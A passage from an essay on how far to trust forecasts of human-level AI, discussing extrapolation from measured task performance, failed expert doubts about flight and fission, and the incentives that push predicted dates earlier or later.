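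A sceptic can accept every measurement in that argument and still object to its last step. The measured tasks are mostly in software, and the graph does not show that a machine able to program for a year could also run a shoe shop for a year. Simon made a similar leap from chess and logic to all human work. Forecasts from measured performance are therefore a different kind of prediction only while they stay within what has been measured, and extending them to human-level AI relies on judgement again. This leap is smaller than Simon's, because current systems already do many kinds of work, whereas the programs of 1957 each did one.

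Today's forecasts also respond more to events than the old ones did. AI Impacts observed in 2015 that, apart from the very oldest, earlier and later predictions gave fairly similar dates, which it took as weak evidence that new information had little effect on them. That is no longer true, since the date in its own survey moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues find that dates from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing have all moved earlier. They think this agreement strengthens the signal, but the forecasters read one another's work, so it is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

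Choosing the most recent reference class would reverse the argument. Most of the large errors in forecasts scored since 2022 were underestimates, so a doubter who expects forecasters to repeat their latest mistake should expect today's predicted dates to be too late. That inference is also unsafe, because the scored forecasts covered particular abilities over a few years. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has too few settled forecasts to show how much to trust anyone's probabilities for AGI.

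### Flight and fission

People also made failed forecasts about technologies that did arrive. In 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, by which he meant about 10%. Fermi led the team that produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

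Wright and Fermi knew as much about these problems as almost anyone alive, so their mistakes show that an expert's doubt doesn't prove something is far away. Fermi's is the weaker example, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, and his estimate may have been reasonable given what he knew.

The obvious reply is that people tell these stories because flight and fission succeeded. Plenty of people rightly doubted perpetual motion machines, but nobody repeats their doubts as a lesson. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he used to like a similar story, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Then he noticed that the story had the same form as an argument he found absurd: people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine.

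Drawing a general lesson from either story requires showing how often such doubts or worries prove wrong. Alexander thinks nobody has done this, and that it may even be impossible in principle. The same objection applies equally to using Simon and Minsky as a warning about today's forecasters, since people remember them for how wrong they were. Davidson's list of 11 advances has a similar fault because all of them succeeded, though he tried to allow for this in his more conservative estimate.

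A fair test would start with predictions rather than outcomes. Davidson suggests collecting the technologies that people predicted between about 1850 and 1920 and that seemed crazy at the time, then counting how many arrived. He did not carry out this study. Until someone does, the cases of Wright and Fermi show that expert doubt does not settle the matter, but they provide almost no evidence that human-level AI is close.

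### Rewards for early and late dates

The sceptics' best surviving point is that forecasters have an incentive to predict early dates. A founder who says AGI is three years away can raise more money than one who says thirty, and reporters are more likely to quote the bolder date. Researchers who depended on DARPA faced the same temptation in the 1970s. Honest experts may also be too optimistic because, according to AI Impacts, people who are optimistic about a field are probably more likely to become experts in it. Both effects would make the dates the public hears too early, even if today's methods are much better than Simon's.

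But people can also lose their reputations by predicting human-level AI too early. Muehlhauser found that few experts seemed to discuss it as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the founders' mistakes. A researcher who said nothing, or chose a date after their own retirement, avoided the risk of being embarrassed by a failed prediction as Minsky was. If many people reasoned like this, the cautious forecasts of later decades were partly a reaction to embarrassment rather than an independent judgement of the problem.

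Commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued about whether this had happened to Cotra. One suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed her answer beforehand, without any deliberate deceit. The commenter suggested that if she had used a better figure for progress in algorithms, she would have adjusted some other number to keep the date respectable. She has since moved her date earlier, in the same direction as general opinion, and said that the change came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from events.

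Alexander replied that looking into it had made him believe this less. He said that the study Cotra used for algorithms was the only one available, and that her date would still have been far too late if she had rounded its figure up instead of down. The commenter answered that Cotra's update listed about five other changes that brought the date forward, so she could have adjusted plenty of other numbers. This shows that pressure could have affected the result, but not that it did. The commenter conceded that the theory is very hard to disprove.

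The two kinds of pressure probably affect different people. Company leaders raising money have more to gain from predicting an early date, while researchers at universities or charities have more to lose. The scores for 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern, since company leaders expected slightly too much and most other groups too little, but differences in what they knew could also explain the scores. Sarma and colleagues give some weight to investment because investors lose money if they are wrong. That makes spending more informative than a date given in an interview, but early investors can still profit from exaggeration if they sell before the deadline.

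Even a correct theory about forecasters' motives is hard to use to improve a predicted date, because nobody knows how many years to add to correct for ambition or subtract to correct for embarrassment. Another commenter in the same discussion repeatedly tried to adjust forecasts for what people might want others to believe, and found this "easy to justify mentally, but also actively misleading". The commenter did better by looking at what forecasters said and how their earlier forecasts had turned out.
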